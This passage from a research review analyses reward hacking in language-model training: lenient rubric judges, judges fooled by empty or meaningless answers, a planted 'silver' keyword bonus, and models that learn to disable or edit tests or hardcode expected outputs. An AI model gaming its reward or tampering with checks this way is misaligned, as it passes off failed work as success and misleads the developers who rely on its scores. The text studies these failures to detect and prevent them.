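Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6 percent, the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak and strong judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

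The largest group, 32.9 percent, involved criteria that require two things. The grading instructions already required the judge to refuse credit unless an answer met every part of a criterion, so a reminder in the prompt is evidently not enough.

The first ibuprofen criterion is an example, because it requires both the advice about food and the reason for it. The table compares a careful judge with a lenient one that gives full credit for the advice alone.

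| Answer | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Take it with food, because it can irritate the stomach, and rest the knee." | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| "Take it with food, rest the knee, and avoid it if you have kidney disease." | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The second answer gives no reason, so the careful judge withholds the 1.0 and awards (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, while the lenient judge awards full marks. If both answers are in the same group, the lenient judge's scores push the policy to cover one more item on the list instead of explaining its advice. The lenient score is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues because it reverses the order of the two answers.

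Splitting the criterion into two worth 0.5 each would make the judge's work easier but also change what the rubric rewards. A careful judge would then give the second answer 0.83, and it would still beat the first. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether advice without a reason is worth anything, which the rubric's writer must decide.

### What a rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. To separate this failure from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

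| Panel rating without the rubric (1–7) | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Their explanation is that a rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer can go wrong. In the rubrics they examined, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or other unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. Over training, satisfaction of the presence criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while satisfaction of the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

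Longer answers contained more false statements, largely because they contained more statements overall. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not run the obvious test, which would be to retrain with a more balanced rubric, and they ran each configuration only once.

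The comparison without the rubric was also not entirely neutral. Its instructions asked the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable view of medical advice, but it tilts the result against the style that training had produced. The same policy's overall rating fell by 1.02 points in this comparison but by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts. The finding that ratings fell seems fairly secure, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

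### Judges that accept worthless answers

Besides giving real answers too many marks, judges can accept text that doesn't answer the question at all, even when they are given the correct answer. Huang and colleagues had success using an off-the-shelf model as a second check on mathematics answers, then tried to improve it by fine-tuning. Among answers that the string rule had rejected, the tuned checker recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and its precision also rose.

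The tuned checker was nevertheless a worse source of reward. After about 450 training steps, its scores surged while GPT-4o's marks for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or long, meaningless text. Its best benchmark average was 55.6 percent, lower than with the untuned checker and barely higher than with the rule alone.

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer. In the worst case, a small mathematics model accepted 77.9 percent of one kind. Judges that write out reasoning before their verdict were generally easier to fool than checkers trained to output only a verdict. One verdict-only checker accepted at most 1.1 percent of any kind in the main results, and a policy trained against it showed no sign of hacking.

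Larger judges were harder to fool, but not reliably. In these tests, the general model Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost none of the trick answers. But in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy trained with the same model as its judge degenerated into producing short phrases that announce a solution without giving one. A judge that resists one list of tricks may still fail on others, and training against it can find them.

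Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that model judges lean towards accepting answers. In one mathematics comparison, a judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers, while a string rule accepted none but rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. Exceptions include a reward model that accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

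The review also covers attempts to make judges harder to fool. One attempt fine-tuned judges on text known to fool them, which cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found text that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

Judges that reason at length can also be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When policies were trained against judges that gave a score directly, the training judge's scores soon diverged from the reference's, and giving those judges rubrics did not prevent this. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored very highly with the reference, but one did so with a systematic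 pattern of text that persuaded judges without doing what the user had asked. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where this 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons against a much stronger model.

This result complicates checking one judge against another, because a policy learned to fool GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge from the rubric study, without ever training directly against it. Nothing similar appeared in the rubric runs, which used a different scoring method and stopped much earlier. But a high score from a second judge is weaker evidence if both judges share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes because their errors overlap.

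### What a stronger judge can fix

A model judge removes the crudest exploits of string rules. It can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar notation, and it should give little credit to a bare list of keywords if the criteria concern what the answer says. But it can also accept empty or meaningless text that an exact comparison would always reject. In mathematics, a rule already rejects nearly every wrong answer, so given this risk, a judge is safest as a second check on answers the rule rejects, preferably one that outputs only a verdict. Medical advice has no comparable rule, and a rubric works better there than a single overall mark.

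Reward hacking can also return when a judge has a hidden preference. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a rubric score for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as certain words or an answer's praise of itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

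A stronger judge wrongly credits far fewer criteria. In the rubric study, using one also reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, according to one panel member's ratings. But a stronger judge still cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubric before training starts.

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric as it is but ignore a random 30 to 50 percent of its criteria at each training step, the same ones for every answer in a group, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. In the science runs with the largest policy, the stronger judge's score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, instead of 21.5 without this change. The height of the peak hardly changed.

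## How a rewarded keyword takes over during training

When Wang and colleagues added bonuses for irrelevant features to rubric scores, hacking began as early as step 68 for one kind of feature and as late as step 478 for another. Such differences are hard to study with a model judge because its verdicts are noisy. Prime Intellect's keyword experiments avoid this problem by using a program that checks only whether a text contains one particular word.

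The company's researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to write short texts under strict rules. One prompt asks for a short response about the benefits of exercise and sets nine checks. The response must have exactly five sentences of 8 to 15 words, each starting with a different letter and containing a word of at least five letters. It must include "energy" at least twice, use at least 20 different words, repeat no word more than three times, be all lowercase, and contain no commas.

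The *visible score*, from 0 to 1, measures how well the text meets these checks. The *hidden score* is 1 if the text contains an unrelated word, usually "silver", and 0 if it doesn't. The reward combines them:

reward = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden.

The weight w sets how much reward the word earns, and the prompt never mentions it. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. The post doesn't give the value of w or the number of repeated runs, and its tables show one figure per setting.

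### From one sighting to half of all stories

To test how rare an exploit can be, Prime Intellect dropped the nine checks and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded a different word. The third column below is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸, where p is the baseline rate.

| Rewarded word | Baseline rate | Chance of at least one use in 128 rollouts | Steps until half of outputs use it |
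|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 18% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 33% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 45% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 87% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | Practically 100% | 0 |

A rare exploit is slow to spread, but its rarity gives little protection in a long run. At the start of training, about four batches in five contain no "Tuesday". Because the reward checks nothing else, those batches give training nothing to reinforce. Even if the rate never rose, however, 20 batches in a row would have only about a 2 percent chance of containing no "Tuesday", and the full run of 12,800 rollouts would contain about 20 uses. The rate does rise, because each use makes the next one more likely. By step 100, 47.7 percent of the stories contained the word, and the rate was still climbing.

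The baseline rates are rough estimates. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 sampled stories, with "Tuesday" appearing in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent, so the true order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

Prime Intellect reports that when the baseline rate is above 1 percent, each doubling saves about three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below that. However, its table shows the curve getting steeper for rare words. A doubling saves about 3 steps between "midnight" and "forgotten", but more than 55 between "Tuesday" and "copper".

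A better rough fit is 9 steps plus 14 divided by the baseline rate in percent. This gives 11 steps for "forgotten", 18 for "midnight", 39 for "ocean", 54 for "copper" and 99 for "Tuesday". Five points with uncertain baselines can't establish a formula, but the shape is what we would expect if a word has to appear a certain number of times before its use rises quickly.

### Predicting which exploit takes hold

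Larger experiments support that interpretation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied worthless answers that model judges sometimes accept as correct mathematics, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern, they multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produces it by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying the result by the number of rollouts per step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the number of times per step that training would initially reward it.

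A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained for 300 steps of 256 rollouts, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's production rate alone in two. The step at which exploitation began was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure.

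These results also qualify Prime Intellect's claim that there is no safe level of rarity. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs sampled from the original policy matched any of the 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues had to raise these rates to get exploitation, which they did by fine-tuning the policy on data that contained the patterns. Three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold.

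"Tuesday" started at an exposure of about 0.2 and still reached nearly half of all stories in 100 steps, so the threshold of 1.92 isn't universal. The forest runs apparently used a single prompt, so each time the keyword appeared, the model learned about the exact prompt it would see next. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 100, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. In practice, a keyword does need some minimum starting exposure to take over in a finite run, but that minimum depends on the training settings.

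Prime Intellect's condition that an exploit must have a nonzero probability rules out very little, because a language model that samples its words gives some probability to almost any text. The expected number of times the exploit will appear and be rewarded over the planned run is more informative.

A baseline rate is a weaker guide to when hacking takes over if the training settings differ. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Changing the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts or the learning rate also changed when the same starting policy reached it. Lyu and colleagues mostly held such settings fixed,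 which probably explains why their simple product did so well.

Wang and colleagues found that hacking started later when the rewarded feature was less strongly associated with successful answers. When a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, even before the feature's own bonus has much effect.

When an exploit occurs once in tens of thousands of outputs, measuring its rate by counting requires a very large number of outputs. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate the rates of rare exploits by starting a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. One reason is that most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that didn't mention cheating. The trend in the estimates predicted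 which exploits would emerge, but the test was easy, and it used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

### Changing the visible score

In the runs with nine checks, the model could also earn reward by doing what the prompt asked. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the hidden bonus the same but changed how it calculated the visible score.

| Visible score | What happened to it | Steps until half of outputs contained "silver" |
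|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every check passes | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | At 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any check passes | At 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest when the model could not improve the visible score, and more slowly when it could improve the score gradually. Prime Intellect concludes that the two rewards compete and that tasks of moderate difficulty are the most resistant to hacking.

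The middle rows support little of that conclusion. Deng and colleagues ran each test configuration ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5 percent. If keyword runs are about as variable, single runs that took 47, 51 and 58 steps are practically indistinguishable. Prime Intellect's figures suggest such variation, since a separate run without a system prompt took 64 steps in what appears to be the same set-up as the 58-step run.

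The last two rows also fit the competition account poorly. The average of all checks rose by 0.28 and the average of seven by only 0.18, so the model apparently had more to learn from the full set. Yet with the full set, the keyword took over sooner, by 19 steps. The twofold difference between 38 and 77 steps is harder to attribute to chance, but these are the lowest and highest values from five single runs.

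#### A ban that did not work

Prime Intellect then added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation. This sped up the hacking. According to the company, so many English words contain a "v" that the rule put a high visible score out of reach, leaving the keyword as the easiest source of further reward.

The ban was never much of a deterrent. If it was one of ten equally weighted checks, breaking it lowered the score by (1 − w)/10 while the keyword added w, so using "silver" would raise the score whenever w was above 1/11, or about 0.09. A text about exercise that already contained "active" or "improve" had failed the check anyway, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty. This explains why the ban didn't stop the keyword, but not why the keyword took over faster.

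#### Instructions in the prompt

The company also varied the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, and repeated this experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| System prompt | Takeover step, 1B model | Takeover step, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Do not write about metals or metallic colours | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring patterns | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

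Telling the models to avoid metals sped up the takeover in both cases. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models are bad at following "do not". If so, this is another effect of baseline rates. Counting how often each untrained model writes "silver" under each prompt would test the idea, but the post doesn't include those counts.

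Permission to optimise for scoring patterns had no consistent effect. The smaller model hacked faster with it, but the larger one did not. Prime Intellect also concludes that the larger model hacks more slowly because it has more capacity. Without a system prompt, the two models differed by two steps.

### How two reward terms compete

The competition depends partly on how the training code turns scores into advantages. Take a group of eight rollouts with the same visible score, only one of which contains "silver". That rollout scores w more than the others. The group mean rises by w/8, so the rollout ends up 7w/8 above the mean. The standard deviation of the eight scores is w · √(1/8 · 7/8), or about 0.331w. GRPO divides one by the other:

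A = 0.875w / 0.331w = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The weight cancels out, as long as nothing else varies. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47.)

Now suppose that w is 0.1, the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the rollout with "silver" has an average visible score. After weighting, the standard deviation is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the visible part and 0.033 for the keyword part. The total reward has a standard deviation of √(0.18² + 0.033²), or about 0.183, so the rollout's advantage falls to 0.0875/0.183, or about 0.48.

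| Group of eight, one with the keyword | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| Flat visible score, w = 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.0875 |
| Flat visible score, w = 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.00875 |
| Varying visible score, w = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.0875 |
| Varying visible score, w = 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00875 |

When w is 0.1, the division causes variation in the visible score to shrink the keyword's advantage by a factor of more than five. Without the division, the keyword contributes the same amount whether or not the visible score varies. The average gradient is then the weighted sum of a visible part and a hidden part, so a strong visible part does not reduce the hidden one.

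*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the result with division. When several uncorrelated rewards are added together, the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example, this is about 0.18 for the keyword and 0.98 for the visible score. If the visible score stops varying, the keyword's correlation rises to 1.

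Their translation experiments show the same effect with two plausible rewards, one for accuracy and one for easy Japanese. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and training favoured readability. One Llama model eventually stopped writing Japanese and returned simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. A judge preferred that model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time. Leaving out the division raised this rate to 42.6 percent for Japanese but lowered it from 33.2 to 28.3 percent for Chinese, so the division was not the whole problem.

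Ichihara and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately before adding them, which raised the two figures to 68.8 and 71.7 percent. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a similar method. Separate normalisation helps when every reward measures something worthwhile, but it would be a poor choice for the keyword runs. The hidden score would have an advantage of 2.65 in the example even while the visible score was varying, and lowering w would no longer help.

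#### What the keyword runs probably used

The keyword runs probably did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Prime Intellect's *Bring Your Own Algorithms*, a documentation page for its training software, defines the default advantage as the reward minus the group average. *Advanced Configurations*, which lists the settings for Prime Intellect's hosted runs, includes no option to change this default. The runs also likely used a group size of eight, since a sample configuration in Prime Intellect's getting-started guide uses that size with a batch of 128.

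If so, the fall from 2.65 to 0.48 can't explain the results, and any competition must come from elsewhere. It may come from how the software averages over a batch. According to Prime Intellect's later documentation, the software discards text with zero advantage and averages the loss over what remains. If the visible score is flat and only one of the 16 groups contains "silver", the other 15 groups drop out, and the remaining group counts 16 times as much as it would if they had stayed in. A flat visible score would then strengthen the keyword's gradient without any division by the standard deviation. The May runs may not have used this rule, but many optimisers have a similar effect because they enlarge updates when recent gradients have been small.

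Chance also affects how quickly the word takes over. When visible scores vary, "silver" sometimes appears in a poor text whose total advantage is negative, and training then makes the word less likely. With the numbers above and a bell-shaped spread of scores, this would happen in about three in ten appearances. When all texts get the same visible score, every appearance in a mixed group makes the word more likely. The average effect is the same in both cases, but when scores vary, bad luck in a rare word's few early appearances can delay it considerably.

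### The variance peak and the words that came along

Prime Intellect divides a takeover into three phases. At first "silver" is almost absent, then its rate climbs to about half over roughly 20 steps, and finally nearly every output contains it. In every run where hacking occurred, the variance of the hidden score within groups peaked within two steps of the word's rate passing 50 percent. The company presents this as the mechanism behind its other findings.

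The timing of the peak in variance follows mostly from arithmetic. The variance of a yes-or-no score is p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs with the word, and it is largest when p is one half. Prime Intellect defines the takeover as the moment when the word's share passes one half, so the two events have to coincide if the groups are alike. The peak therefore gives no warning beyond what the word's frequency provides, but it does indicate that the word spread fairly evenly across prompts. If half the prompts always produced "silver" and the other half never did, the overall rate would be 50 percent but the variance within each group would be zero.

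The same formula helps explain why the takeover starts slowly and then speeds up. If we treat using the word as a single yes-or-no decision with probability p, the average push on its log-odds, without division, is w · p(1 − p). The push is about 160 times stronger at 50 percent than at 0.16 percent. In this simplified model, the length of the slow early phase is inversely proportional to the starting rate, much as in the forest stories and in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

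Rewarding "Tuesday" in the forest stories also changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that a weekday fits an adventure story better than a fairy tale, so the model began telling a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story. Training reinforces whatever tends to appear around the rewarded word, so a sudden shift in apparently unrelated words could help reveal a bonus that nobody knows about.

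Something similar happened in ChatGPT, though nobody had planted a word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing tendency to mention goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of those that mentioned goblins.

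The habit also spread to prompts where the reward did not apply, in nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI attributes this partly to reusing model outputs as examples for later training. The models also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons more often. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still showed the habit. These models were much larger, and the reward favoured the word only on average, so the effect does not seem to require a small model or an all-or-nothing bonus. The case provides no evidence about competition between rewards.

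### Dynamics or specification

Prime Intellect introduces its view as complementary to the specification account, but concludes that reward hacking is a problem of gradient dynamics rather than specification. The keyword experiments support only the first, weaker claim.

All five designs in the visible-score table ended with "silver" in at least half of the outputs. The designs changed how long this took, which matters if training stops early, but none prevented it. Setting w to zero would remove the incentive at any level of difficulty. The sweep does not cleanly separate dynamics from specification, because averaging the checks and requiring all of them are different scoring rules. Its results show that one part of a specification can affect how quickly training exploits another.

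Experiments that keep the scoring rule fixed give better evidence for the role of training dynamics. Deng and colleagues found that reordering the same programming tasks could let training run 96.6 percent longer before hacking became dominant. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs, one on hard problems and one on easy problems, with the same judge and starting policy in each pair. In seven pairs, exploitation took hold only on the hard problems. It never took hold only on the easy ones.

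The planted keyword also differs from most exploits because a model can use it and still do the task well. A text can pass all nine checks and contain "silver", and the average visible score rose to 0.95 even as the word took over. A program that returns stored answers usually does so instead of solving the problem, so getting better at the task may protect a model from that exploit more than it did here. An exploit that comes in degrees, such as padding, could also spread differently, which Prime Intellect lists as still to be tested.

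The company sells training services and uses the post to launch a programme of free credits for experiments on its platform, so it has an interest in showing that small, cheap runs are informative. It also released the environment, which makes the findings easy to check.

The best-supported finding is that when a word alone earns reward, training can make a model use it much more often, even if the model used it very rarely at first, and that rarer words generally take longer. Lyu and colleagues' runs support the same relationship for very different exploits. An unreachable visible score plausibly also speeds up a takeover, since the effect was large and could arise in several ways. Confirming the ordering of the other designs and the effects of the prompts would take repeated runs. Ten runs of each of the five designs would cost about $32, at the $0.64 that Prime Intellect reports for its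 small-scale demonstration.

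## Why some models exploit a flawed score and others do not

Any language model can write "silver", so models needed no skill to exploit the score in the keyword runs. Cheating on a programming test is harder because the model has to come across a weakness in the test and write code that exploits it. Models trained on the same flawed test differ widely in how often they do this.

### Ability and habit

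EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a separate secure checker tests whether the code really works. Some exploits require only a particular string in a comment, while others are hard even for strong open coding models. The problem descriptions contain hints, presented as specifications, logs or error messages, that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw.

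EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the number of attempts per problem, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but had more trouble than it expected getting the models to exploit the checkers. They learned to do so very slowly, if at all. In one typical run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits in that gap were genuine attempts to solve the problem that had bugs but passed weak tests. Prompting the models to look for exploits worked, but EleutherAI considered this too unlike ordinary training to be useful.

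The group then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example outputs. The group trained the models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploited when asked to | Exploited when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

Qwen and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, were about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them without being asked. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from what a model does unprompted, so training would have far more exploits to reinforce in a model like GPT-OSS. EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains its slow Qwen runs, but it had not yet tested the idea by training GPT-OSS with the same reinforcement learning.

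### A few bad examples before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied where such a habit can come from. In its number puzzle, the model must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy score is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a program can check exactly. An output with a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 0 counts as an exploit. Training used the proxy score and a basic format reward, but not the true reward.

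In a study of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test when reinforcement learning started directly from the released models. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the loophole was open to them throughout.

Many developers first fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues did this with 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the test when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter didn't catch those solutions because it relied on the same test. They made up about 1.2 percent of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

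After this warm-up, the models still almost never cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, the exploitation rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80 and 90 percent, then exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

The training settings may explain why so few examples were enough. If each step sampled eight rollouts for each of 32 puzzles, a model that copied the 1.2 percent rate would produce about three exploits per step. Lyu and colleagues saw no pattern take hold below an exposure of 1.92, and three is above that. If the models also copied o4-mini's tendency to cheat when stuck, most exploits would be the only success in their group, and GRPO gives a lone success the largest possible advantage.

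In another test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the warm-up data at 2,000 examples and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them exploits. All three small models generally began exploiting earlier when the share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B, whose exploitation rate had stayed below 20 percent after the original warm-up, reached about 80 percent with all three shares. The 5 percent set contained only 100 exploits, fewer than the original data had, so the share of exploits seems to matter more than their number.

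Good examples in the warm-up may also make exploitation less likely. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct exploited the test about 60 percent of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but about 19 percent after a warm-up in which 5 percent of the examples were exploits. The other 95 percent showed how to solve the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, and the two figures come from different evaluations.

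#### Telling the model about the loophole

The most detailed comparisons use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Treatment | Exploitation | Success at the real puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | Did not take hold | Improved |
| Warm-up with 1.2% exploits | 96% | Fell |
| Same warm-up without the exploits | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |
| Warm-up with exploits, then a notice about the loophole during training | Near 100% with the notice, almost none without it | Fell early, then partly recovered |
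| Warm-up with exploits, then a ban in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% with a mild ban, zero with a strict one |
| Warm-up with exploits, then a penalty for exploiting | Below 20% | Kept improving |

The first three rows use the same base model and flawed checker. Removing fewer than 200 examples from the warm-up made the difference between almost constant exploitation and almost none. This is strong evidence that a model's earlier training can matter as much as the flaw in the score.

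The notice told the model that it could disable the test and would then pass. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. During training the model used the loophole nearly every time, but it almost stopped when Khalifa and colleagues removed the notice. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way. They conclude that the models had learned to associate the exploit with the notice rather than to use it generally.

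One drawback of the method is that a group produces no gradient when every rollout in it cheats successfully, which may explain the early fall in true reward. The notice also has to describe the loophole, so a developer who can write the notice could often repair the test instead.

The penalty works even though an exploit still scores higher than an honest failure. At the highest penalty setting, an exploit scores 0.25, a failure 0 and a real solution 1. In a group with four solutions, three failures and one exploit, the mean is about 0.53, so the exploit has a negative advantage. Without the penalty, the mean would be 0.625 and the exploit would have a positive advantage. In a group with no real solutions, training would still reinforce the exploit. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the model being able to solve a fair share of the puzzles, as this one could.

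#### Exploitation on other tasks

The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models up to three visible tests per problem from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, and kept the other tests hidden. GPT-5-nano then judged whether the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. The share judged to be cheating rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder LeetCode problems, the trained models' rates were 10 to 14 percent.

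The models mostly cheated in a new way, by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into their code. They seem to have learned something broader than a single trick. The judge was imperfect, but its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

### Measuring the habit before it shows

Qwen3-8B rarely cheated after its warm-up, so counting exploits would have given little warning. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for earlier signs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems using a test program with three known weaknesses, and measured true performance with a complete test set. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent.

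At regular intervals they showed the current model a fixed set of problems and submitted solutions and asked three questions about each:

- Does the solution really solve the problem?
- Would a limited test accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass the test while failing the task?

Two other models scored each answer from 0 to 5. Answers to the question about correctness were the first to cross the chosen threshold, around step 27. Answers about the test crossed it at step 47, and answers about the mechanism at step 103. Exploitation did not reach a sustained rate of 25 percent until step 164.

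The order is informative, but it doesn't show that the model understood exploits before it first used them. In one of the paper's examples, from step 40, the model described an exploit as a correct solution. When shown a fixed set of exploits, the model treated them as correct 82 percent of the time at step 40 and 14 percent at step 200. At step 200, it also acknowledged 74 percent as wrong. Plausibly, the model stumbled on exploits, training reinforced them, and the model became better at recognising them as exploits before it used them often.

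For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues used the share of fixed exploits for which all three answers scored at least 4.

| Share of exploits fully explained | Time until sustained exploitation |
|---|---|
| About 0.15 | More than 60 steps |
| About 0.35 | Within about 40 steps |
| About 0.55 | Within about 20 steps |

This measure also predicted how severe the exploitation would be. Some checkpoints (saved copies of the model) exploited the tests less than 5 percent of the time but could already explain most of the exploits. Twenty steps later, their exploitation rate averaged 37 percent, compared with 25 percent for checkpoints that had started at 15 to 30 percent but explained few exploits. The questions therefore added information beyond the current exploitation rate. However, they were built around weaknesses the researchers already knew, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw would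 have no such questions.

#### What happens when the proxy changes

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when it was exploiting the tests about 40 percent of the time, and continued training under different rewards. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, the model shifted to exploiting whichever one remained, and did so 49 to 61 percent of the time after 60 steps. Its ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

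Switching to the complete tests cut exploitation to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the model could still explain about as many of the fixed exploits as before. When the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, exploitation climbed back to 25 percent within 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

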